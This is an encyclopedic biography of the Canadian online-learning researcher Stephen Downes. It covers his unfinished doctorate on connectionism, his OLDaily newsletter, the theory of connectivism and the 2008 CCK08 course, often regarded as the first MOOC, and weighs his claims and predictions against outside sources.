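# Stephen Downes: philosopher, online-learning researcher and author of OLDaily

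## From philosophy to online courses, 1980s to 2001

Stephen Downes (born 1959) is a Canadian specialist in online learning who trained as a philosopher. He worked at the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal research agency, from November 2001 until he retired on 8 April 2026. Many people in education know him through OLDaily, an email newsletter of links and commentary on educational technology that he has published since May 2001. Others know him for the 2008 course he ran with the Canadian educator George Siemens on connectivism, the theory that learning consists of forming connections in a network. The course is widely regarded as the first massive open online course, or MOOC. Before joining the NRC, he spent more than thirteen years teaching and building software in Alberta and Manitoba. Most of the record of those years comes from Downes himself, much of it written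 long afterwards, but a few outside documents survive to check it against.

### Philosophy and the unfinished doctorate

Downes took a BA (1986) and an MA (1987) in philosophy at the University of Calgary, specialising in the philosophy of science and in epistemology, the study of knowledge. He then began a doctorate at the University of Alberta in Edmonton. He does not have a PhD, although some reference entries credit him with one from Alberta. He writes in *About Stephen Downes* that he completed "all but his dissertation", and his curriculum vitae lists him as a doctoral candidate, "All But Dissertation", dated 1993. *Stephen Downes*, a profile by EDUCAUSE, the American association for information technology in higher education, lists only the BA and the MA.

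He wanted to write his dissertation on connectionism, the view that minds or machines work through networks of simple units whose connections change with experience, rather than through stored rules. For example, a small network might learn to tell birds from other animals. It has three input units, which switch on for wings, feathers and fur, and one output unit, which stands for "bird". Each input is linked to the output, and each link has a weight, a number that starts at zero. The output switches on when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than zero. If it stays off for a bird, the weight of each active input goes up by 1. If it switches on for another animal, the weight of each active input goes down by 1.

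The first case is a robin, which has wings and feathers. The sum is zero, so the output wrongly stays off, and the weights for wings and feathers rise to 1. The second is a bat, which has wings and fur. The sum is 1, so the output wrongly comes on, and the weight for wings falls back to 0 while the weight for fur drops to −1. The network now classifies both animals correctly. It also correctly classifies a dragonfly, which was not among the cases, because wings alone now add up to zero. Nobody wrote in a rule that feathers matter and wings do not. The network stores that knowledge across its three weights, which were adjusted after the two mistakes.

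In a large network, a single concept may depend on thousands of weights and not be stored in any single place. Downes cared most about this. In *My Viva* (2015), he wrote answers to the questions of an oral examination he had never sat, and named "the semantics of distributed cognition" as the most original part of his thesis.

Downes had drafted the proposal in the summer of 1990, after a conference on connectionism at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver. He posted *The Network Phenomenon* on his blog, Half an Hour, in March 2009, and a copy remains on his site. *The Network Phenomenon* argues that connectionism vindicates classical empiricism, the doctrine that all knowledge comes from experience. Downes meant the empiricism of David Hume and John Stuart Mill, not twentieth-century logical positivism. He set out the traditional objections to classical empiricism and tried to answer them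 by showing what networks can do, covering perception, the structure of thought, inference and justification. He warned that the work was largely a survey and that many of its arguments were only sketches.

His doctoral committee turned down his proposal that fall. As Downes recounted in *TNP* (2009), a post that accompanied the proposal, the members rejected as ridiculous the idea that people could think without propositions, or reason by metaphor and similarity instead of logical form. They also said the project would be beyond him. They wanted a dissertation on mental content, or what thoughts are about, but he had denied in the proposal that mental content exists. Downes wrote them a 30-page overview of that field within a couple of weeks. They liked it, but he had lost heart and gradually gave up the programme.

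This is only Downes's side of the quarrel, written nineteen years later in a post that also says how angry he still was. Even so, much of it supports the committee. He concedes that the proposal was overly ambitious and short on research, and that one chapter of it might have made a better topic. In *My Viva* he says he didn't get the degree because the examiners did not want him to work on network theory, but they had welcomed his second topic, and he was the one who left. He published some of the proposal's ideas in a 1992 paper on similarity as a foundation for artificial intelligence, and he says that all his later work on networks of content and on knowledge is based on the rejected proposal.

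### Teaching by telephone and by text

During this time he earned his living as a tutor for Athabasca University, Alberta's distance-teaching university. From November 1987 to December 1994 he taught logic and critical thinking, mostly by telephone, to students across Canada. In the later years he also drove to remote communities to teach in person. In a year-by-year memoir, Downes (2020) describes his attempts to move beyond telephone teaching. One system, "compugraphics", combined a phone call with images sent directly from one computer to another. The first course he developed was a critical thinking course for this system. He also ran a bulletin board on his desktop computer that students could dial into with a modem. It failed because of long-distance charges and because, by his estimate, 99 percent of his students had no computer.

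The Painted Porch came next, and it grew out of a kind of game called a MUD, or multi-user dungeon. A MUD is a text-only program on a server that many people can enter at once. Players read descriptions of rooms and type to move about, pick things up and talk to each other. Downes heard about MUDs from fellow philosophy students in about 1988 and learned to program one. In 1994, he, Jeff McLaughlin, Istvan Berkeley and Wes Cooper opened a version for teaching on Athabasca's servers, which they called a Multi Academic User Domain. The name "Painted Porch" recalls the colonnade in Athens where the Stoics taught.

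Critical thinking students at Athabasca and philosophy students at Cariboo College in British Columbia used it, and in 1996 it hosted a conference of Canadian distance educators. These details come from Downes's *Career Highlights*, which also calls it the first such service in Canada, a claim that rests on his word. Downes (1995) had described what he saw as its advantage earlier, in *The Painted Porch MAUD*, arguing at a June 1995 seminar that MUDs were easier for users than MOOs, a related kind of environment in which people had to learn how to create objects. The seminar's host, Diversity University, ran a MOO.

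### Assiniboine Community College

In January 1995 Downes moved to Brandon, Manitoba, to work as a specialist in distance education and new media at Assiniboine Community College. The college taught its distance students by telephone and with printed course packages, and his job was to move that teaching to the web. The programme for his 1997 talk *Web-Based Courses* confirms the post and the work.

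Downes first had to show his colleagues that the web could be used to teach anything. He turned his notes on fallacies from a class at Grande Prairie Regional College the year before into web pages called *Stephen's Guide to the Logical Fallacies*. In *Fallacies (SEP)*, Downes defines a fallacy as "a common error of reasoning". A false dilemma, for instance, offers two choices when there are more. In a 2013 interview, preserved on Hal Fan Hour's *A Few Words on ePortfolios* (2013), he explained that he had wanted students to spot fallacies by recognising familiar patterns of argument, much as the toy network above sorts birds from bats.

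He let anyone use the Guide for free, under a licence he modelled on one for MUD software. Independent sources support his statement that it spread early and lasted. Vavra (2004), in *Fallacies Explained*, a course page at the Pennsylvania College of Technology, thanks Downes for material downloaded from the Assiniboine site on 23 May 1996. Moekle (2008), in *Logical Fallacies*, a handout for a Stanford writing course, took all its definitions from the Guide. The Guide is still online, and Downes says that nothing he has written since has been as popular.

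The first full course, "Introduction to Instruction", followed in 1996. Downes built it with Conrad Albertson and Shirley Chapman as part of a certificate that Manitoba required of its college instructors, and he calls it the province's first web-based course. To run more of these courses, he wrote OLe (Online Learning Environment), a learning management system, which is software for delivering course material, discussion and assessment online.

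The basic unit in OLe was the module, which Downes defined in *Web-Based Courses* as two or three hours of instruction that makes no reference to the course around it. Fifteen or twenty modules made up a typical 40-hour course. Each module combined static and dynamic pages. Static pages held material that stays the same whoever teaches it, such as the properties of triangles. Dynamic pages held the instructor's directions and topical material, and could be rewritten by the instructor at any time. Students followed the dynamic pages, visited static ones where directed, and always returned to where they had left off. The program drew test questions at random from a pool so that students could not pass the answers around.

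The college had earlier set up a single discussion board for a whole course, but students ignored it, so OLe put links to discussion inside the lesson, at the point where there was something to discuss. Its pages had few buttons because, as Downes (2010) explains in his documentation for the system, he thought a full set of tools on every page distracted people from the content.

The college used OLe for its General Business Certificate, and the Brandon Adult Learning Centre offered high school courses on it. Development stopped in 1999, when it received no funding and Downes left for Alberta.

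### "The Future of Online Learning"

Over two weeks in July 1998, Downes wrote *The Future of Online Learning*, the essay that made his name in the field. His managers wanted a plan, and he wrote the essay to answer them and defend the work he was doing. He has said that it described the future as he thought it would, and should, unfold. Downes (1998) opened with the teacher alone in front of a standardised class. "In ten years," he wrote, "this model will be seen in many quarters to be obsolete."

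His prediction about bandwidth has held up best. The standard connection in 1998 carried 28,800 bits per second, enough for about a page of text or a few frames of video, and Downes expected fast access to become cheap and available everywhere. Reviewing the essay ten years later, Downes (2008) noted that home connections were almost a hundred times faster and that video had become an everyday use of the internet. He had also put some hope in low-orbit satellites, but admitted that satellite internet had changed little. SpaceX's Starlink began selling such a service to households in 2020.

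He also described the Personal Access Device, or PAD, a touchscreen computer the size and weight of a clipboard, with wireless internet, that would replace book, notebook and pen. Downes predicted that it would arrive in about five years, cost about $300 and become the dominant tool of online education. In 2008 he declared this proven, citing Microsoft's tablet edition of Windows and cheap machines such as the Asus Eee. That was generous, since the Eee was a small laptop without a touchscreen. Apple's iPad, which went on sale in April 2010 at $499, fits his description best. He was right about the device, but it arrived seven years later than he predicted and cost more. Tablets did reach schools in large numbers, where they are used alongside cheap laptops.

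Downes was mostly wrong about schools themselves. He expected large regional schools to look inefficient and to give way to community learning centres of about 200 students, with meeting rooms and laboratories in place of classrooms. By 2008 he was describing teaching as "largely unchanged". Even after the pandemic put much of the world's schooling online within weeks in 2020, classes returned to school buildings when they reopened. His more modest forecast in the same chapter, that the line between campus and distance courses would blur, did come true. Students on campus now routinely get readings, assignments and grades through a learning management system.

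The fourth prediction, the "triad model", split the teacher's job in two. An instructor anywhere in the world would supply the expertise and grading, and a facilitator near the student would give practical help and encouragement. Downes expected institutions to divide in the same way, into distant providers of courses and local hosts. This happened in some places. Downes later found a report on the University of Florida, which had added on-site facilitators to distance programmes and thought they improved the quality. But most large online programmes have operated without local hosts.

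In *Career Highlights*, Downes writes that the essay "correctly predicted most developments in the field". That is fair for its predictions about equipment, but much less so for those about institutions, which had reasons to stay as they were that faster connections did not remove.

### MuniMall and learning objects

In March 1999 Downes joined the Faculty of Extension at the University of Alberta, where the distance education researcher Terry Anderson had helped recruit him. His task was to build MuniMall, a website with courses, news and reference material for the staff and elected officials of Alberta's municipalities. He adapted gRSShopper, a program he had developed from OLe to manage his own website, and added a mailing list.

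The RSS in that program's name is a web format that lets other sites and reading programs collect a site's new items automatically. The site keeps a small file listing each item's title, address and a short description. A reading program fetches the file at intervals and shows whatever is new. In his memoir of the newsletter, *25 Years of OLDaily* (2026), Downes dates the format to "1998 or so", but Netscape released the first version in March 1999. His own feed was number 31 in Netscape's directory.

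MuniMall opened in 2000 and that year won the award for best educational website from NAWeb, a Canadian conference on web-based teaching. Downes says it supported the faculty's programme in municipal government for ten years. The site was meant to be an online meeting place where people in local government would discuss their work and improve it, but in a peer-reviewed article, *Limitations to developing virtual communities in the public sector*, Stefanick and LeSage judged that the project "was not an unequivocal success".

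At Alberta he also wrote a paper on learning objects, which are pieces of teaching material that stand on their own so that different courses and institutions can reuse them. EDUCAUSE names this paper and the 1998 essay as his best-known work. He credits Wayne Hodgins with the idea, in 1994, and contributed his own experience from several years of running courses on that principle.

Downes's example at Assiniboine was compound interest, which courses in financial mathematics and accounting both have to teach. The college could write the lesson twice, or write it once as a self-contained module and use it in both courses. A learning object can be shared in the same way beyond one college. It needs metadata, a standard description of its subject, level and format, so that strangers can find it and software elsewhere can use it. When a consortium called IMS published a specification for such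 descriptions, Downes saw that it suited the modules he already had. A lesson meant to fit every course cannot refer to any particular one. OLe had dealt with this through its dynamic pages, which kept the compound interest lesson the same in each course and let the instructor put a discussion of that month's interest rates beside it.

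## OLDaily, Half an Hour and public speaking, 1998 to 2026

Downes sent the first email issue of OLDaily, short for Online Learning Daily, on 15 May 2001, though he was already writing similar material by 1998. The OLDaily information page gives 2001 for the email edition and 1998 for the web and RSS edition, but RSS did not exist until March 1999. *Stephen Downes digital research laboratory* (2005), a blog post recommending his site, also dates OLDaily to May 2001. It puts his first dated links with commentary in 1998 and calls the site the world's first educational blog, without offering evidence. Downes traces his regular posting to 18 December 1996, when he copied a short tip about web page sound from a bulletin board.

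He was in Australia at the time. Tim van Gelder, a philosophy professor at the University of Melbourne, had seen the Guide to the Logical Fallacies and hired Downes for three months to put philosophy applications online. Almost nobody was following Downes's site by RSS, so in his Melbourne office he added a "subscribe" link and set up his software to send the items by email. As Downes recalls, 25 people signed up before he had sent anything. The first issue linked to four articles about higher education, but none of the links works today.

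### How Downes makes the newsletter

Downes produces OLDaily with gRSShopper, a program he adapted for MuniMall and has kept rewriting since. It collects new items from the feeds of sites he follows. He picks a few and writes a short comment on each, and the program publishes the result as a web page, a feed and an email.

Downes used RSS to point to other people's articles, while most sites use it to announce their own. In an OLDaily item, the title and link lead to someone else's work, and the description contains his comment. By his account, only one other person, Scott Leslie, was still doing this when blogs became popular.

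For a time Downes also ran a more automatic system, Edu_RSS, which he described to an Australian audience in *The Buntine Oration* (Downes, 2004). It gathered the feeds of two or three hundred educational technology blogs, compared each item with a text pattern for a topic such as learning objects, and republished the matches as a feed on that topic. He controlled which blogs and patterns it used but, unlike with OLDaily, did not have to read items before they went out. A sidebar next to *Hiatus* (Downes, 2006) lists more than 200 feeds, from the US Department of Education to the blogs of individual teachers. One belonged to Mark Oehlert, whose current newsletter Downes recommended twenty years later in *Signals and Field Notes #32* (Downes, 2026).

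OLDaily's rules for choosing items are public. It leaves out mergers, partnerships, layoffs and other routine business news, and takes only forward-looking items, such as a new approach to online learning. Items need not be recent, since a six-month-old essay may have become newly relevant. They can come from discussion lists, personal pages or the press, and from neighbouring fields such as publishing and software design. In *2018 OLDaily Reader Survey*, Downes (2018) added that he won't link to anything behind a paywall, which is one reason he covers little from Europe.

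In a one-paragraph item from 19 October 2026, *Another upcoming publication*, Downes (2026) links to a blog post by Colin Beer about a forthcoming paper that compares universities with hospitals. He gives Beer's argument in two quotations: hospitals have developed ways to connect information, professional judgement and action, while universities have adopted some of the same technology without the organisation to make it effective. Then, declaring himself "totally off topic", Downes asks whether we would be concerned that people didn't need hospitals any more if anyone could become healthy just by using a chatbot. He leaves the reader to apply the question to universities. He does not say whether Beer's thesis is right, but he raises the question of how much the institution matters if people can get the result without it, which the quotations do not address.

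He can be much blunter. In the issue of 5 January 2026, Downes (2026) criticised Alex Usher, a Canadian higher education consultant, who had accused the national association of university teachers of imposing "purity tests" over minor differences. Downes replied that the differences were significant and that the sector had long fought over them. They included performance-based funding, which had recently led to strikes and protests in Quebec, and research contracts with industry. He gave some reason for each objection but ended by calling it disappointing to see Usher "line up with the banking industry", a charge he did not explain.

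That issue had seven items and carried the label "100% human-authored". In November, Downes (2026) made a similar statement about his research in *Keeping Up with AI When the Classroom Is the Frontier*, commenting on Marc Watkins, who has an AI agent curate a newsletter for him. Downes wrote that he instead finds and filters sources with his own "hard-earned pattern recognition skills", and that each person must make that choice for themselves. Both statements are self-reported.

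On the newsletter's 25th anniversary, 15 May 2026, Downes counted 40,876 posts in his database and 6,584 issues of OLDaily. That is about six posts an issue, which fits the "six to eight or so" he promises readers. Of the posts, 1,467 were his own articles, and most of the others were links with commentary. The archive also held 591 presentations and 186 publications. OLDaily is a weekday newsletter, but those 25 years had only about 6,520 weekdays and he took breaks, so the issue count probably includes weekend issues or weekly digests.

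One break began abruptly on 6 March 2006, when Downes suspended the newsletter and the website indefinitely, telling readers that he was tired and had nothing more to give. He spent three weeks on the Magdalen Islands in the Gulf of St Lawrence. In early April he was still on hiatus but travelled to Tennessee to give a talk he had promised (Downes, 2006). By 21 April he was saying that the break was nearly over (Downes, 2006, *A Conversation With Stephen Downes*).

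### Half an Hour

Downes puts his longer writing on a separate blog, Half an Hour. Its motto is "A place to write, half an hour, every day, just for me." He had started it by March 2006, when OLDaily's sidebar listed it among its feeds, and in June Downes (2006) linked to its posts from the newsletter. He has not kept to the daily schedule. The archive list beside Downes's *Survey Results* (2026) shows one to six posts in most months since 2020 and no posts in some months.

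The blog holds essays, transcripts of talks, conference notes and drafts. Titles in Downes's *Feed Record* range from "What I've Learned From Philosophy" to "Why I'm Voting NDP". In September 2026, the blog's list of popular posts included two early pieces. "How to Write Articles and Essays Quickly and Expertly", a practical guide from September 2006, had 114 comments. "What Connectivism Is", a February 2007 statement of the theory behind the 2008 course, had 55. Both counts are high for Downes, who dropped comments from OLDaily because usually nobody posted any.

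Downes also writes essays that are longer than his OLDaily items. In one of them, *Collective Learning*, Downes (2026) argues that teachers do not need to judge people to help them learn. He starts with the Canadian Forces, who review a training exercise to find out how to make the team more capable, not to grade each member. Air crash investigators likewise try to find out how a whole system failed, including how a pilot's training led to a bad decision. Schools, by contrast, tell students not to copy from each other and sometimes grade them on a curve, so that they cannot all succeed. The examples support his view of how teams improve, but they are weaker support for doing without individual tests, because pilots and air traffic controllers must pass many of them before they can join the team.

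### Readers and critics

The most specific outside account of OLDaily's influence comes from Ben Werdmuller, a co-founder of Elgg, an open-source program for building social networks. In 2004 he and Dave Tosh wrote a white paper on social spaces for learning. Downes called their proposal "visionary" and told readers that a student's portfolio could be a "continuing presence in an online community of discourse", much more than a place to store files. Werdmuller says in his anniversary tribute, *A quarter of a century of open educational technology* (2026), that this comment directly inspired his work on Elgg, which started his career. The idea was already in the white paper, but Downes saw its value early and brought it to the attention of people in the field.

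Downes once published his own list of who should have won the Edublog Awards, an annual prize for education blogs. It included Course Profiles, a Facebook application for students at Britain's Open University. Its developers, who had about 2,600 users at the time, announced his choice in *course profiles not edublog award winner*.

Downes received 64 replies to the 2018 survey and called this a response rate of 0.3 percent, which implies a mailing list of between 18,000 and 26,000 people. He described subscriptions as static. By January 2026, he was saying in *Stephen's Retirement FAQ* that his readership was "down quite a bit" from its heyday, which he attributed to the many good newsletters that now compete with his.

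Most survey respondents liked OLDaily, as one would expect of subscribers who chose to reply. Respondents also complained that some pieces assumed technical knowledge they lacked. One reader found the newsletter less "deep" or "revolutionary" than before, and wondered whether people were writing fewer blogs or the subject had become mainstream. Another had trouble telling when Downes was describing a source and when he was giving his own opinion. Downes accepted this criticism, and said that when he gets it right the two voices "sound like a chord". He promised to work on the typing errors and pay more attention to schools, but he refused to make the technical items easier and advised readers to skip them, as they would in a newspaper.

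### Talks and awards

Some people who struggled with the newsletter preferred his talks. The blogger Karyn Romeis admitted that much of OLDaily went over her head, but she could keep up when he spoke. Her *Stephen Downes re-appears for a moment... with a gem!* (2006) describes a talk from the time of his hiatus, in which he said that education is about the pursuit of a good and meaningful life, not about technology or learning.

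Downes gave a great many talks. *Toronto at CAUCE 2006* (Downes, 2006) describes his plans for a single trip, on which he would speak in Toronto, fly overnight to Britain for a closing keynote, and go on to Milton Keynes, Manchester, Innsbruck and Vienna. When George Siemens announced that he would stop giving keynotes, Downes explained why he would continue. He has no standard talk and tries to address a different question each time. He wrote that most of his major ideas came together between five in the morning and the moment he walked on stage. He posts his slides and recordings online for anyone to use. In *Beyond institutions*, a London School of Economics blog post, one listener called his view of education "utopian" and "anti-institutional", and meant it as praise.

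The Buntine Oration sets out much of the thinking behind OLDaily. Downes delivered it in Perth on 9 October 2004, at a joint conference of two Australian educators' associations. He began with learning objects, which he had once hoped would make learning material available to anyone who wanted it. He argued that publishers and software companies had instead built "a separate internet". They bundled the objects into packages that only a learning management system could open, so students could not view them directly in a browser.

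Instructors had to find material through federated search, which sends a separate query to every collection in a network. This was slow and returned only the vendor's description of each item, whereas Google could also consider how many other sites linked to a page. A standard called learning design then fixed what students would see and in what order. Downes objected, citing David Wiley's "reusability paradox", which holds that the more closely a learning object fits one objective, the harder it is to use for anything else.

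Downes thought the designers of online learning had made a common mistake with new technology by copying the course and the class, just as the first film-makers had pointed a single camera at a stage play. He wanted teachers and students to publish learning material the way bloggers publish posts, and programs like Edu_RSS to collect and sort it. Order would emerge from the links people made, without anyone planning the whole.

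Downes was right to call the learning design standard a dead end, since few institutions ever adopted it. But most now pay for the learning management systems that he told his audience to question. Some of his larger claims were also weak. He called the network of blogs that Edu_RSS created a neural network, but a neural network adjusts its own connections. Downes picked the sources for Edu_RSS himself, and he doesn't describe the program learning from its errors. He also said that people must "leave language behind" for a mixture of images, sound and text, but OLDaily is still mostly text more than two decades later.

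In December 2005 Downes won the Edublog Award for Best Individual Weblog, and he announced the win in OLDaily (Downes, 2005). Josie Fraser, who organised the awards, describes a contest among peer-nominated blogs in ten categories. Downes had four nominations that year, and he says in *Edublog Awards* (2005) that he had also won one award the year before. Will Richardson, another finalist for best individual blog, wrote in *EdBlogger Awards 2005* (2005) that the company he was in was even better news than the nomination, and named Downes first.

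### Paying for OLDaily

OLDaily is free to read and has no advertising. While Downes had a salary, he needed donations only for running costs. In January 2018, Downes (2018) thanked donors for more than $1,800, enough to keep the newsletter online for another year. He has said that his annual appeals never raised close to what it would cost to produce OLDaily without a day job. He expected little to change after retirement. In *What I learned from a year on Substack*, Downes (2021) noted that only five percent of the journalist Casey Newton's readers paid for a subscription, and guessed that fewer would pay for something they could get for free.

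In the retirement FAQ, he promised to publish until the anniversary in May 2026 and to continue after that only if the community supported it. He would go on if 100 people gave $10 a month, and was undecided about anything less. A hundred people would be about one reader in 200 if the list were the same size as in 2018. He had reached 3 percent of the target on 1 April. Downes (2026) reported 7 percent a few days later in *Support OLDaily*, and by 15 May he had about a quarter, with no corporate or institutional money. He called this disappointing but carried on, writing, "But how could I stop, really?"

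Later that month, Downes (2026) said that money was his biggest worry and that his consultancy had no clients. On 11 September, in *Work 2026*, he was still appealing for paid subscriptions and asked readers which of his projects they valued most, but he gave no new figure for the target (Downes, 2026). OLDaily was still appearing in late November and was free to everyone.

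## Research at the NRC, connectivism and the first MOOC, 2001 to 2026

Downes joined the NRC's Institute for Information Technology in Moncton, New Brunswick, in November 2001. According to his curriculum vitae, he was a senior researcher who studied learning objects, online communities and new media, and developed products with universities and companies. The NRC's *e-Learning* web page, archived in October 2006, gave the research group's goal as helping to develop "a world-class e-Learning sector in Canada".

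One of his early projects there was eduSource, which linked Canadian collections of learning objects. He also worked on digital rights management software, and in 2016 he and his colleague Rod Savoie received a US patent in that field. Downes says that between his work on learning objects and the MOOC he was best known for "E-Learning 2.0", a 2005 article about online learning in the age of blogs and social networks. By then he and Siemens were working out the theory behind their 2008 course.

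### Knowledge as connections

Downes explains connectivism in full in a journal article, *Connectivism* (2022). He counts two things as connected if a change in one can cause a change in the other. A network learns when it gains or loses members, when connections form, break or change in strength, or when its members start to respond differently. Downes means this literally. In the toy network that learned to recognise birds, the knowledge was the three weights and the learning was the change in them. In a person, the connections are between neurons.

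The process works without anyone in charge. For example, if several metronomes stand on a board resting on two cans, each swing nudges the board and slightly speeds up or slows down the others, until they all tick together.

Downes holds that knowing something means being organised in a way that lets you recognise it. A man meeting his mother at a crowded bus station recognises her at once, without checking each face against a list of features. Downes thinks people judge expertise the same way. A senior doctor watches an intern at work and judges whether the intern acts like a doctor, which depends on too many small things for any test to cover. In his view, the teacher's job is therefore to demonstrate, and the student's is to practise and reflect.

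Downes applies the theory to societies as well as brains. Starlings can turn as a flock although each bird responds only to a few neighbours, and the shape they make is a property of the whole flock. Similarly, he argues, scientists together know far more than any one of them does. The evidence is much better for brains than for societies. Learning changes the connections between neurons, but there is no agreed way to measure what a society knows. Downes suggests looking at crime, health and happiness, which also depend on many things other than learning.

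### The four conditions

Downes sets four conditions for a network to learn well. He took the terms for them from a 2005 talk by Charles Vest, a former president of MIT, about why American universities succeed.

Each member must be autonomous, acting on what it receives and on its own state without waiting for orders. When a hawk approaches the edge of a flock, one starling turns, its neighbours react, and the whole flock moves. The members must also be diverse. A disease that kills one plant can destroy a field sown with a single variety, and Downes thinks a society that prizes sameness has a similar weakness, because it is slow to notice a large change such as global warming.

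Openness means that new members and new ideas can get in. Downes's example of a closed network is Apple's devices and software, which keep customers from leaving but limit what they can do. Interactivity means that knowledge comes from exchanges among the members, not only from a centre. A class can come to know more than its lecturer if the students question and correct each other, but not if each student only receives a copy of what she knows.

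These examples give good reason to think that such networks adapt quickly, but they do not show that the beliefs formed in them are true. Rumours also spread fast among free, varied and well-connected people. In his memoir, Downes admits that in 2009 he and others were thinking about how much good social networks were doing and "didn't imagine it being used against us".

### What Downes and Siemens each contributed

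Siemens coined the name "connectivism" in *Connectivism: A Learning Theory for the Digital Age*, an essay he published online in December 2004. He and Downes had been exchanging emails since the late 1990s. Two months before the essay appeared, Downes gave the Buntine Oration, "Learning Networks", in which he described networks whose members receive input from others, organise it and pass it on. Connections in these networks grow stronger when they carry a lot of traffic and weaken when unused. He wanted online learning to be an environment that people live in.

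When Siemens's essay appeared, Downes wrote that he had already been advocating most of its ideas. Siemens's addition, he said, was to turn principles for organising learning into a theory of learning. He called it a substantial contribution that people would remember long after they had forgotten his comment. Siemens therefore named connectivism and first stated it as a learning theory. Downes contributed a philosophy of networks that went back to his 1990 dissertation proposal on connectionism, and later the four conditions.

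Siemens and Downes still disagree about where knowledge is. Siemens sees a person's brain and social contacts as one large network, so some of what you know is in your friends or on Twitter. Downes sees them as two networks that affect each other through perception and conversation. If you lost your phone, Siemens could say you had lost some of your knowledge, while in Downes's view you would only have lost a way to reach other people's knowledge.

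### The 2008 course

Connectivism and Connective Knowledge (CCK08) was a twelve-week course offered through the University of Manitoba, starting in September 2008. Siemens and Downes designed it to demonstrate connectivism as well as teach it. They supplied a list of topics, readings and guest speakers, and told participants to choose what interested them and decide for themselves what would count as success.

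Participants wrote on their own sites, and Downes says in an October 2013 interview on Hal Fan Hour that about 170 blogs took part. His program gRSShopper collected their new posts by RSS and sent everyone a daily newsletter of links. He modelled the method on what a neuron does and summed it up as "aggregate, remix, repurpose, feed forward". A participant might gather several posts on a topic, combine them, adapt the result to her own job and publish it on her blog, where gRSShopper would collect it for the newsletter.

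The course had a wiki, live sessions and discussion forums in Moodle, a learning management system, so the frequent claim that it had no central platform is only partly true. In the early weeks 560 people posted more than 1,000 messages in the introductions forum, and an instructor advised those who felt overwhelmed to move to their blogs. Siemens and Downes dropped the Moodle forums from later courses.

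*The Ideals and Reality of Participating in a MOOC* (Mackness, Mak and Williams, 2010) is the best source for enrolment and participation numbers. About 2,200 people registered, including 24 who paid a fee to enrol for credit. At the end, 1,870 still subscribed to the newsletter, but far fewer took an active part. The paper gives two figures for active participants, about 150 people and 14 percent of the total (about 300). The larger figure probably counts everyone who posted more than once or twice, since the researchers found 301 people active enough to survey.

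The Canadian educator Dave Cormier coined the term MOOC to describe CCK08, the first course to have the name. There had been open online courses before it. In the 1990s Downes took a large course about the internet that anyone could join by email. David Wiley at Utah State University opened a course to outsiders in 2007, and Alec Couros at the University of Regina did so early in 2008. CCK08 was new in its size and in how much of it took place on participants' own sites, so careful writers call it the first MOOC "of its kind" or the first connectivist one.

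### What participants said

Mackness, Mak and Williams had all taken the course and wanted to know whether the four conditions held in practice. They sent a questionnaire to 167 bloggers, 132 forum users and the two instructors, and 90 people (30 percent) replied. The researchers then emailed further questions to 58 volunteers, and 22 answered. Their findings about the four conditions come mainly from those 22.

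Thirteen of the 22 rated the importance of autonomy at 9 or 10 out of 10, and one had joined only because there was no rigid schedule. But people new to the subject wanted more guidance, and one complained that the course was "all over the place". The participants were diverse, but those who needed help got little. Someone with dyslexia found the long forum threads tiring, and another person gave up because the discussion had become too hard to follow.

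Anyone could join, but some participants took openness as an invitation to share their work and others simply as free access. Interaction suffered most. Aggressive posts drove some people out of the forums and back to their blogs, and many settled into small groups of like-minded people. One participant kept up with four to ten others.

Mackness and colleagues concluded that the conditions can undermine each other. The more open and varied a course is, the harder it is to support everyone, and rudeness from a few participants left others less free to speak. They suggested some moderation and clear rules about unacceptable behaviour, but said their sample was too small to settle the matter. Since they surveyed only active participants, they may have missed the people who had the most trouble. In a later paper, *Connectivism and Dimensions of Individual Experience*, Tschofen and Mackness (2012)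 again saw a growing tension in MOOCs between the connections that learning is supposed to need and the needs of individual learners.

Downes dismissed the 2010 paper as of limited value because it surveyed only 22 people. That ignores the 90 questionnaires, but it is a fair criticism of the evidence for the four conditions. His main reply, in the 2013 interview, was that participants struggled without structure because they had never learned to do without it. He said that buses on fixed routes work well for simple journeys but not for delivering milk, and that most of work and life is more like delivering milk. This explains why participants struggled, but the course still served worst the people who most needed to learn how to study alone. Downes seems to have recognised this problem. He writes that he took such observations seriously, and in 2010 he and Rita Kop taught an open course on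 the skills needed for learning in a network.

### The MOOCs of 2012

The New York Times called 2012 "the year of the MOOC", referring to a different kind of course from Downes's. Companies such as Coursera and Udacity offered recorded lectures and automatically marked tests to very large classes. Downes calls these xMOOCs and his own kind cMOOCs.

He objects that an xMOOC puts the old lecture course online. Everyone follows the same material on one site, and students succeed if they learn what the instructor knows. He compares this to telling people how to swim and having them repeat it back, while in a cMOOC the instructor gets into the water with them. An xMOOC is also expensive because somebody has to produce its content, whereas a cMOOC can link to what is already on the web. He accepts that there is room for both and that students will start with the simpler kind and move on to the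 other, which fits what the newcomers in CCK08 said they wanted.

Critics of MOOCs often point out that few people finish them. In *The 'Course' in MOOC* (2012), a post copied on Hal Fan Hour, Downes answered that finishing a cMOOC makes no more sense than finishing a community. He compared it to a television series, where people watch the episodes they like and nobody thinks they have failed if they miss one. In the same discussion, Andy Lane of Britain's Open University suspected that most people who complete MOOCs are already skilled and privileged learners, and that the courses therefore do little for people whom education has left out. Replying to another participant, John Sener, Downes argued that a community can support its own members without expensive experts. But in CCK08, the members who needed the most support often did not get it.

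### Is it a theory of learning?

The most common criticism of connectivism is that it is about teaching, not about how people learn. Pløn Verhagen of the University of Twente called it a "pedagogical view" in 2006. In 2008 Rita Kop and Adrian Hill concluded that it did not seem to be a separate learning theory, but that it was helping to develop new kinds of teaching that give learners more control. *More on Connectivism*, a post on Athabasca University's site The Landing, calls it a theory *for* learning rather than *of* learning, and says it is more useful that way.

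In an April 2014 blog post, Downes (2014) argued that it is the established theories that fail to explain learning, because each relies on a "black box". Behaviourists do not say how a reward changes behaviour, and constructivists, who hold that learners build models of the world, do not say what a model is or how anyone builds one. Downes offers four mechanisms instead. In Hebbian learning, neurons that are active at the same time become connected. Neurons can also connect because they are next to each other. In back-propagation, a network uses its errors to correct its connections, working backwards from the output. In a Boltzmann network, the connections gradually settle into a stable state, like a pond after a stone is thrown in.

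These are real mechanisms, but they come from neuroscience and computer science, and they fit any style of teaching, including lectures, which also change the connections in a student's brain. Downes also concedes that the brain may not use back-propagation, and that we will probably never match a specific change in the network to a specific piece of learning. The distinctive part of connectivism is its advice to teachers, as Verhagen, Kop and Hill said.

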